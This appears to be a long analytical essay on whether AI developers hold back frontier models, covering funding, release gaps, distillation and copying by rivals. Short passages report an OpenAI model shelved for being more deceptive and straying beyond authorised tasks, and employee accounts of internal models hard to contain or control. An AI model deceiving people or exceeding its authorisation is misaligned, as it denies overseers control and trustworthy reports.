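OpenAI depends more heavily on outside money. Its revenue in 2025 was about $13.1 billion and running its models cost about $8.8 billion, which left $4.3 billion towards research and development that Sevilla and colleagues put at $15 billion. By August 2026 its annualised revenue had risen above $40 billion, according to Josh You and Lynette Bye's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026), but it planned to spend $50 billion on compute alone that year. Without any sales, it would need to raise that $50 billion from investors, plus money for salaries and other costs. Anthropic's fundraising in 2026 shows that investors will provide such sums to a developer whose sales are growing quickly.

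Roughly half of OpenAI's 2025 spending on inference went to people who used ChatGPT without paying. OpenAI could free up compute by giving these users a much weaker model, or none. It would lose no subscription revenue at first, but it would lose future subscribers and the advertising income it has begun to seek.

SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic and Google for $2.17 billion a month, or about $26 billion a year, and its AI business drove the company's first profit since going public. A developer with spare chips could pay for research this way without selling any model, though SpaceX's chips go to competitors.

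Google and Meta can pay for research with advertising revenue. Their lenders and shareholders look at the whole company, so neither company has to justify each new data centre with sales of AI models. A decision to withhold a model would also be harder to spot in their accounts than in Anthropic's. But their resources are limited. In June 2026 Epoch AI forecast that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, as summarised in its *The finances of AI*. After that, the group as a whole would have to borrow or draw on savings to build faster. Google would also give up cloud revenue if it kept its best models from business customers.

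Some investors will pay for research at a company with no product. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 and said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. It comes closest to the strong version of the scenario because it withholds everything. But $3 billion would have paid for only about four weeks of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026. A small company with a much better idea than its competitors can work for years on that budget without releasing anything, but it cannot match their scale.

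A government could pay far more than a developer and would not need customers. In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of about $40 billion a year, less than 5% of the American defence budget of roughly $900 billion in 2025. If the cost quadrupled annually, it would reach $640 billion a year after two years, which probably only a national emergency would justify. A government programme would best fit Kokotajlo's case of a cold war between superpowers.

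The table gives a rough judgement for each source of money. It leaves out the unmeasured version, because a developer that sells its best models has no lost revenue to replace.

| Who pays | Strong version: best models withheld, sales small | Lagged version: customers wait some months |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 16 months if compute costs keep quadrupling, about three years at level costs if it can escape some contracts | As long as customers stay |
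| OpenAI | Only with more than $50 billion of new money a year | As long as customers and investors stay |
| Google and Meta | Several years at level costs, less if they keep expanding quickly | Indefinitely |
| Investors in a start-up without a product | Years, but with far less compute | Not applicable |
| A government | Years at 2026 costs, perhaps two if costs quadruple annually | As long as it chooses |

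The lagged version costs much less because the developer still makes most of its sales. Suppose Anthropic's sales had run exactly one quarter behind, and it had taken in $11.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 instead of $17.0 billion. Leaving out the donation charge, it would have lost about $3.9 billion, and its June cash could have covered losses of that size for more than eight years. The cost would be higher if a competitor sold an equally good model during the delay, since some customers would not come back.

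## What developers have released and what they have held back

Developers have usually had a new model for weeks or months before releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about six months of testing and safety work. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic released the first version in June 2024, so if Amodei meant that version, the company had it for two to five months before release.

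These dates come from the developers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that outsiders cannot independently find out which models a company uses internally or what those models can do. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires companies to submit quarterly summaries about internal use, but the summaries are confidential. Even a developer may struggle to date a model's first internal use, because no customer depends on a fixed version and staff can keep changing it. Employees can also have an advantage when customers get the same model on the same day, because developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and sell versions that refuse some requests.

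### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented gap of 2026 between internal use and outside release is for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff in general could first use an early version on 24 February, according to the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. Results during training had pointed to unusually strong abilities, so the company first spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model might damage internal systems, which was the first time it had delayed internal use for such a review. On 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, Anthropic gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. It never put this model on general sale.

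Anthropic said it held back Mythos Preview because of the risk of misuse. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and attackers could have used that skill as easily as defenders. Anthropic added that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it to hold the model back.

Running costs and a shortage of chips may have contributed. The preview price was $125 per million output tokens (words or parts of words), according to Parekh. Anthropic and OpenAI charged about a third of that, $40, for their top models in November. Anthropic also rented SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in May, a month before it put a similar model on general sale. But neither problem explains why partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, since a company that was merely short of chips could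 have charged a high price and allowed any use.

Anthropic's researchers had a model that outsiders could not use for their own research. The company judged that this made little difference at the time. It attributed the unusually large gains in Mythos Preview to causes other than AI doing research, and concluded that the model did not compress two years of progress into one. However, it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model, and METR's October estimate put Anthropic's pace close to that threshold.

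### One model in two versions

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for general use, doesn't respond to prompts about security, biology, chemistry or distillation, according to the article *Behold Mythos!*. For most office work, customers had a model as good as the one Anthropic's staff were using, 15 weeks after those staff first got Mythos Preview.

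Unlike the other blocks, the block on distillation protects Anthropic's lead as well as the public, because distillation helps a competitor copy a model's abilities. Of everything Anthropic held back in 2026, this comes closest to the research motive that the scenario assumes, but it restricts only one use of a model that anyone could otherwise buy.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were available for three days after launch. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an export-control order that the company received on the afternoon of 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, and to comply, Anthropic had to disable both for every customer. The letter gave no details. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the demonstration Anthropic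 reviewed showed only a few minor flaws that were already known. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the action disproportionate.

A government order like this can widen the gap without any decision by the developer. This one also interfered with research because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Such delays are costly because a model earns high profits only until rivals catch up. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, made this point later that month and added that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred government-approved companies (quoted in Willison, 2026).

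Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement when it returned to the market. On 9 November it released Fable 5.2 for general use and Mythos 5.2 for organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research, which have to apply for access.

### OpenAI's unreleased models

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than before and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited about a month longer for an upgrade.

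Misuse and misalignment affect the gap differently. A model that could help criminals is no less useful to the company's own researchers, who can keep using it while customers wait. But a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a poor research assistant, and letting it work on the developer's own systems is risky. Withholding a model from customers does not by itself stop staff from using it, but if a developer applies the same standard to both groups, withholding a misaligned model slows internal research too.

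Some unreleased models became known through their results. Retraction Watch reported that on 6 October OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz wrote that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. According to Mills, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with an unreleased version of Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

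These results show that OpenAI and Anthropic had very capable models that nobody outside the companies could buy. They show that each model existed by a certain date, but not how long the company had been using it. Both companies were advertising their research leads, which doesn't fit the idea of a company hiding one. Publishing the proofs let them share what their models had found without letting competitors use the models.

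Insiders and customers see different results from AI partly because insiders use more computing. Parekh describes a research run at Anthropic in which an unreleased model produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. That would cost about $1,250 at the top public price, or $3,900 at the price of Mythos Preview. A subscriber who used a $200-a-month plan to its limit would get about 3 million tokens in the same time. Running costs can therefore explain why a consumer plan doesn't include such work, but not why a business willing to pay several thousand dollars can't buy it.

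### What employees told Axios

Mills's 24 November article for the news site Axios drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to them, many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had made these models difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some people thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

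There was also a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal deployment only. Outsiders might then get products for office work, science or mathematics built on these models, instead of direct access. Big Technology had suggested a similar strategy in July for commercial reasons, but the people Mills spoke to reached it through concerns about safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson responded by telling Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson responded, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company might slow down or hold back even when doing so was costly. Neither response rules out internal-only models.

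The article is good evidence that people inside the companies are seriously considering the strong version of the scenario. It is weaker evidence about the size of the gap, because it relies on unnamed people, not test scores, when it describes internal models as "far more powerful" than public ones. Developers nearly always have something better in preparation than what they sell. Some of the employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety and release too much, whereas in the strong version the companies give up sales to do research.

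### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Six days after the Axios article, Amodei described several delays at Anthropic. The company paused general releases because its misuse classifiers, filters that detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) also quotes Amodei on a frontier model that Anthropic kept from full internal deployment while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

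Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision.

| Measure | Effect on customers | Effect on internal research | Gap between them |
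|---|---|---|---|
| Pause general releases until the misuse classifiers improve | Longer wait | None | Wider |
| Delay full internal deployment of one model | Little or none | Later start | Narrower |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | None | Later start | Narrower |
| Postpone pretraining of the next model by at least six weeks | Longer wait | Longer wait | About the same |

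Only the pause on releases widens the gap between when researchers and customers get a model, and Anthropic's stated reason for the pause is the risk of misuse. A company withholding models to speed up its own research would have no reason to add the two restrictions on internal use, but those restrictions are short. If a model's release were paused for six months and researchers waited two weeks, they would still have it for five and a half months before customers did.

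It is also unclear whether the 14-day wait applies to early versions of a model. The pledge, as quoted by Häggström, covers the first 14 days "after training" each model that advances the frontier, but Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview before its training had finished. If the pledge does not cover early versions, researchers could start with one and lose very little time. Outside evaluators might notice this, because Anthropic has given METR and others what CyberScoop describes as "employee-like access" to its models.

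Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, calculates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that 14-day waits throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

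Häggström calculates a longer delay of 84 days, assuming six more generations of Claude before people lose control and no progress during the waits. Lifland's estimate is more realistic about the waits, since researchers can keep working with the previous model.

Amodei wants legislation to impose a longer wait on every developer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland calculates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Häggström objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. Amodei's reason is that the race is close. Lotz quotes him as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company that waited 90 days alone could therefore lose most of its lead.

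*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, even though the company was also moving more than 100 people from its model-building teams to safety work. This suggests that a developer can delay a model by some weeks without frightening its shareholders, though they might react very differently if it stopped selling its best models for good.

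### Evidence of fast release

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. But the public did not always get Google's best model. Neon ranked third in Artificial Analysis's ranking, whereas Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place three weeks earlier, when only selected users could try it.

Revenue growth is the strongest evidence against widespread hoarding of models. Customers can easily switch between the leading developers because their models are similarly capable, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have increased its revenue as quickly as it did in 2026 without selling models close to the best available.

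In the July interview that Big Technology quotes, Altman rejected hoarding on political grounds, saying, "Concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing." He stated his intent clearly but set no deadline, so OpenAI could keep a model for a year and still plan to release it. He also spoke before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and by November the company was warning that safety requirements could slow its releases.

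### Which version the record fits

Most of developers' reasons for holding models back in 2026 were unrelated to research, but nearly all of them allowed the developers' own staff to keep working with the models.

| Reason | Case | Could the developer's researchers still use the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | Mythos Preview, and the November pause on releases | Yes |
| Misalignment | GPT-6.1 Astra, and one frontier model at Anthropic | Less, if the developer applies the same standard internally |
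| Government order | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Yes, except foreign nationals |
| Running costs or too few chips | Possibly Mythos Preview | Yes |
| Research advantage | The block on distillation in Fable 5 | Yes |

The record so far fits the lagged version of the scenario. Customers usually waited weeks or a few months for a model close to the best, and sales grew quickly throughout. The strong version requires a developer to keep several generations of models from its customers, and no developer is known to have done this.

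The lag seems to matter more now, even though it is not getting longer. Anthropic's customers waited 15 weeks for a model comparable to Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI's had waited about six months for GPT-4. But Epoch AI measured a 90% acceleration in progress from April 2024, and METR measured a further acceleration of 1.9 times since October 2025. Together these imply a pace about 3.6 times that of 2022 and 2023, so the 15 weeks contained about a year of progress at the old rate. By that measure, Anthropic's customers were about twice as far behind its staff in spring 2026 as OpenAI's customers had been in early 2023. The comparison is rough because the two estimates use different data. At the low end of METR's range, the 15 weeks contained about ten months of progress at the old rate, still more than the six months for GPT-4.

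Anthropic's pause on general releases is the most likely route from the lagged version to the strong one. The pause was at most three weeks old when Amodei announced it, because Fable 5.2 had gone on general sale three weeks earlier. If it ended in early 2027 with a full release, it would be another lag of a few months. If Anthropic instead trains two more generations while Fable 5.2 remains the best model it sells to the public, and its sales stall, the strong version will apply, even if concern about misuse was the company's only reason for holding the newer models back.

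## How capability passes from unreleased models into products

Customers can benefit from a model they never use. A developer can keep a large model in-house and use its output to train a smaller model for sale. Engineers call this training method distillation. In *AI 2027*, for example, the fictional company OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 in-house and sells Agent-3-mini. Competitors can also distil a model if they can collect enough of its output, which gives the developer a reason not to release it.

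### Matching the teacher's probabilities

To write text, a language model scores every token that could come next, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed a method that compares the model's probabilities with a teacher model's probabilities for all the tokens, including the wrong ones.

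If the teacher gives token *i* the score *z_i*, its probability is

*p_i* = exp(*z_i*/*T*) ÷ Σ exp(*z_j*/*T*),

where the sum covers every possible token and *T* is the temperature, normally 1. Trained networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one answer, as *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) points out, and a higher temperature spreads it more evenly. The student's probabilities, *q_i*, come from its own scores at the same temperature. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

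KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p_i* ln(*p_i*/*q_i*),

which is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. Hinton and colleagues used cross-entropy, which differs from this only by an amount that the student cannot change, so the training is the same.

Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into a", only three tokens are possible, and the temperature is 2.

| Next token | Teacher's score | Teacher's probability at *T* = 1 | Teacher's probability at *T* = 2 | Student's score | Student's probability at *T* = 2 |
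|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 4 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 2 | 45.2% |
| mug | 2 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 1 | 27.4% |
| river | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 1 | 27.4% |

The KL divergence is 0.129. The full loss multiplies it by *T*², which gives 0.52, and usually adds the ordinary loss for the correct token with a lower weight. The scaled KL term pushes each of the student's scores by *T*(*p_i* − *q_i*), which is +0.43 for "cup", −0.06 for "mug" and −0.37 for "river". Ordinary training on the word "cup" would give +0.42, −0.21 and −0.21. It pushes "mug" and "river" down equally, whereas distillation pushes "river" down about six times as hard as "mug".

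The *T*² factor keeps the two parts of the loss in balance. Without it, the teacher's push on "cup" would be only 0.11 and would shrink further at higher temperatures.

Hinton and colleagues first tried distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made only 74, which closed about 90% of the gap. In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected for how rarely it chose 3, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the large network's probabilities for other digits contained information about what a 3 looks like. A developer that wants to keep a dangerous skill out of a smaller model therefore can't rely on removing the examples that show it.

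### Training on chosen answers

Matching probabilities requires the teacher's scores, which developers rarely share in full with outsiders. A simpler method needs only finished answers. The teacher answers a large set of questions, often several times each, a checker discards the wrong answers, and the student trains on the rest as if an expert had written them. The checker can run tests on a program or compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution.

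Checking the teacher's answers can make the training data better than the teacher's usual work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that its R1 model solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition with one attempt at each, and 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. If a teacher gets a problem right only one time in ten, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of giving the student at least one correct answer to learn from.

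A strong model can also write the questions, grade the student model's attempts and supply the rewards when the student learns by trial and error. According to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2025 to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers before training smaller models on them. In February 2026, researchers at a Shanghai university and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents. The plans helped train a smaller model to organise such teams.

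Unreliable grading limits how well a student model can learn from an unreleased one. DeepSeek found that a model grades reliably when it can compare a short answer with a known correct one, but much less well when the task is open-ended, such as a long piece of writing. The student model can then earn high marks by exploiting the grader's mistakes. An unreleased model's skill at mathematics and programming should therefore pass into products more easily than its judgement about subjects such as business strategy.

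### Why a developer might sell only the student

A small model needs less computation for each token, so it is cheaper to run and usually faster. Epoch AI describes distillation as a way to use more compute in training so that inference needs less for the same performance. This tradeoff is typically limited to a few factors of ten, but it is worthwhile whenever a developer expects to serve enough tokens.

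Suppose a teacher model costs $20 per million tokens to run and its student costs $2. The developer has $1 billion of compute for serving customers and can't get more.

| | Student | Teacher at a high price | Teacher at ten times the student's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens | $2 | $20 | $20 |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $40 | $100 |
| Tokens served | 500 trillion | 50 trillion | 50 trillion |
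| Revenue | $5 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion |

The teacher earns as much as the student only if customers will pay ten times as much per token, and few may be willing to. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told the German broadcaster DW that for 98% of customers a difference of one or two per cent "isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more". That is an opinion, not a measurement of demand, but Anthropic's prices also suggest it. The company charged about three times as much for Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, as for its top model in November.

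Making the student adds little to what the developer spends on running the teacher. If the teacher writes 8 million answers of 10,000 tokens each and the checker keeps one in ten, the developer gets 800,000 good examples for $1.6 million. Training the student costs more than $1.6 million, but the developer pays for it only once. It then saves $18 million on each trillion tokens it serves from the student instead of the teacher.

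Price per token is a poor guide to cost when models differ in how often they succeed. If a job takes a million tokens and the teacher completes 90% of such jobs, each completed job costs about $22. The student is cheaper if it succeeds more than 9% of the time and its failures are easy to spot and do no harm. AI research often doesn't meet that last condition, because a bad idea can waste a week of experiments. A developer could therefore sensibly use the teacher for its own research and sell the student to everyone else, even if it had no wish for secrecy.

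A chip shortage gives companies more reason to sell the student model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold, though the two are hard to compare. At those rates, demand outgrows supply by a factor of about three each year, and switching customers to a model that costs a tenth as much to run would offset roughly two years of that difference.

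Faster output also costs more. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it offered a version two to three times as fast for twice the price (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

If the developer in the example sells only the student, its accounts show $5 billion of sales from the student and none from the teacher. Those figures would be the same whether the teacher were slightly better than the student or several generations ahead. Customers get some of the teacher's ability, but only after the developer has trained the student, and only as much as the student can learn. Economic output then reflects what the student can do, and the teacher affects output mainly through the next student.

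### Cases on record

In January 2025, DeepSeek released its teacher model, R1, together with six smaller student models that had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's own answers. Distillation therefore does not have to delay customers' access to the teacher's ability. They wait when a developer chooses not to release the teacher or starts training the student late.

Google used distillation in the same period for the smaller models in its Gemini 2.5 family, while also selling the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Storing a probability for every possible token at each position in the text takes a lot of space, so Google kept only a small selection of the probabilities for each position.

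Meta came closer to the pattern in which customers get only the student model. In April 2025 it announced Llama 4 Behemoth, which had nearly two trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) and used 288 billion of them for each token. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which had Behemoth as its teacher and used 17 billion parameters per token, but held back Behemoth, which was still in training. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used, so Behemoth needed about 17 times as much as Maverick. Maverick did not succeed with developers, so a large unreleased teacher does not guarantee a strong product.

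A similar story about Anthropic remains unconfirmed. The newsletter SemiAnalysis reported in December 2024 that Anthropic had trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and instead of selling it was using it to generate synthetic data and rewards for training the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The next month Amodei denied that any larger or more expensive model had been involved in training Sonnet. Such an arrangement is hard to check from outside because customers see only the smaller model.

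### How much of the teacher's ability survives

DeepSeek's results are unusually useful here because the company tested the teacher and the students on the same problems. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on its first attempt. It includes GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without R1's training in long reasoning, for comparison.

| Model | Hard competition mathematics | Easier mathematics | Advanced science questions | Programming |
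|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The largest of these students kept most of R1's ability on every test. The smallest scored 86% as high as R1 on the easier mathematics test but only a quarter as high on programming, and it did little better than guessing on the four-choice science questions. An easy test can therefore make a student look almost as good as its teacher. If the most valuable work is also the hardest, sales of a small model will reflect less of the teacher's ability than the small model's test scores suggest.

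The savings also depend on the models' designs. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, so the 32-billion-parameter student needs far less memory than R1 but not much less computation. The 7-billion-parameter student needs about a fifth of R1's computation but loses much more ability than the larger student.

DeepSeek trained these students only on examples, and expected that trial-and-error training afterwards would improve them substantially. It also trained another model, with 32 billion parameters, by trial and error without a teacher for more than 10,000 steps. That model solved 47.0% of the hard competition problems, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond human intelligence may still take stronger base models and more trial-and-error training. If so,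 a developer can't reach the frontier just by training students, because somebody has to pay to train the teacher.

Older results vary just as much. In a speech-recognition test, Hinton and colleagues transferred to a single model more than 80% of the improvement gained by using ten models together. They also cite work by others in which the best student model closed only 28% of the gap between a small and a large model.

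Another risk is that rare answers tend to disappear when developers train each generation of models on the output of the last. If a model gives an unusual but correct answer one time in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of not including it. A model trained on a sample that lacks the answer would probably give it even less often, and the next model less often still. In experiments published in *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of small language models, each on the output of the one before, and found that quality fell with each generation. They called this effect model collapse.

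The danger seems manageable for a frontier developer. The same experiments found much less damage when a tenth of the original human text was kept in the training data, and Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that adding synthetic data to real data, instead of replacing it, prevented collapse. A checker also helps, because running a program or checking a proof adds information that did not come from the teacher. Collapse is a greater risk where there is no good checker. Customers' new questions and corrections are most useful in those areas, and a developer that stopped serving customers would lose them.

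### Distillation by rivals

Competitors can collect any output that customers can see. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each announced that others had been distilling their models without permission. Lawfare reports that Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with Claude to Chinese developers using 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its own student models, although many of the exchanges may have been of little use for training.

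On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking data from US AI models. The agencies put the amount taken since 2024 at billions of tokens, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

A US intelligence advisory lists the models that each of six Chinese AI companies allegedly targeted, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* gives several examples. The agencies allege that DeepSeek ran organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok from late 2024, that Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT from mid-2025, and that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They describe fake accounts, resellers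 that hide where requests come from, and prompts that get a model to write out the reasoning behind an answer it has already given. That reasoning is especially valuable for training, and developers often hide it.

The advisory says the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness" but does not accuse the government of directing them. A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

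Buying this much output costs very little. Willison's comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens, so a billion tokens cost $20,000 and ten billion cost $200,000. According to the advisory, DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost leaves out the data it took from American models. At prices like these, the queries would add only modestly to that total. The much larger omission is the billions of dollars American developers had spent building the teacher models.

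### How much copying explains

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers instead described it as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike and a critic of the practice, also called it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, according to Just Security.

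The public documents can't settle this. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents, and the examples it describes are often small. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. They warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Papers like this show that distillation is common, but companies have little reason to publish the largest cases.

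*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers in turn build products on Chinese models that anyone can download. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* goes further, saying that Western developers use Chinese models to train their own, though Sequoia invests in AI companies and is not a neutral source.

The time others take to catch up is better evidence. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open-weight model and finds when a public proprietary model first reached the same score. Other estimates use different tests, and some find a longer lag.

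- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026, up from about three months in October 2025.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026, and of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly.
- The British government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*
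- *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private.

Raschka's own figures for the lag on 3 December were 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American one. The longer lag on private tests suggests that some open-weight models do better on familiar questions than on new ones, so Raschka's 93 days may be too low. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, made the related claim in an April memo that copies made by distillation don't have the full capabilities of the originals, as summarised in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

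All of these estimates count from a model's public release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 15 weeks before the public got Fable 5, a comparable model, and Ergo matched Fable 5 on 1 December. The lag was therefore about 280 days from first internal use, compared with 175 from public release.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is evidence against the view that copying explains nearly everything. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, and by 23 October Moonshot was selling Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched it. Moonshot would have had 52 days to collect answers from Fable 5.1, train on them, and test the result. That is long enough to improve an existing model with new examples, but probably not to build one. Moonshot must already have had a strong model of its own, though it could have used earlier American models to make it.

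### Why copying is a reason to withhold

When a developer releases its best model, rivals can learn from it, and those that learn quickly can also undercut its price. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5. If a copy arrives after two or three months, the developer gives up less revenue by not selling the model at all than it would if copying took longer.

Selling a student instead of its teacher limits what others can copy. Suppose a developer's teacher is six months ahead of its student, and rivals who depend on copying take three months to match whatever is on sale. Those rivals would be three months behind the developer's best model if the teacher were on sale, but nine months behind if only the student were. The doctoral student who described this arrangement to Field and colleagues also gave the risk of distillation as a reason for it.

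OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, and Anthropic blocks some requests that look like distillation. The American agencies also suggest quietly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, which would risk giving worse answers to customers suspected by mistake. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* predicted that the Trump administration would put trade restrictions on some Chinese technology companies, and reported that Beijing was considering export limits on Chinese models. Trade restrictions could protect American developers' sales at home, but would not stop Chinese developers from using what they had already learned.

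How much a developer gains by withholding its models depends on how its rivals keep up, which is disputed. If they mainly distill its released models, they will be stuck near the level of its last release, and its lead will grow. If they rely mainly on their own research, they will pass that level within months and take its customers. Other American developers are a particular problem for a developer that withholds, because they have strong models of their own to distill from.

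Anthropic's pause on general releases may provide some evidence of how much open-weight models depend on copying. Fable 5.2 scores 368 on the index Raschka uses, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If every leading American developer held back its next models and open-weight models then stalled at about 368, copying would look like the main source of their progress. A pause by Anthropic alone is a much weaker test, because open-weight developers could still distil the models OpenAI and Google sell.

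## How national accounts record research done in-house

GDP includes the research that a developer does for itself. Statisticians count it as investment, along with new factories and machines, but they value it at roughly what it cost. So if a developer's AI models let it do five times as much research on the same budget, GDP barely changes.

### What GDP adds up

Statisticians try to count each piece of production once. They can calculate GDP by adding up every producer's value added, which is the value of its output minus the intermediate inputs it bought and used up. They can also add up spending on final goods and services (consumption, investment, government purchases and exports) and subtract imports, or add up the incomes that people and companies earn from production, mainly pay and profits. In principle, all three methods give the same total.

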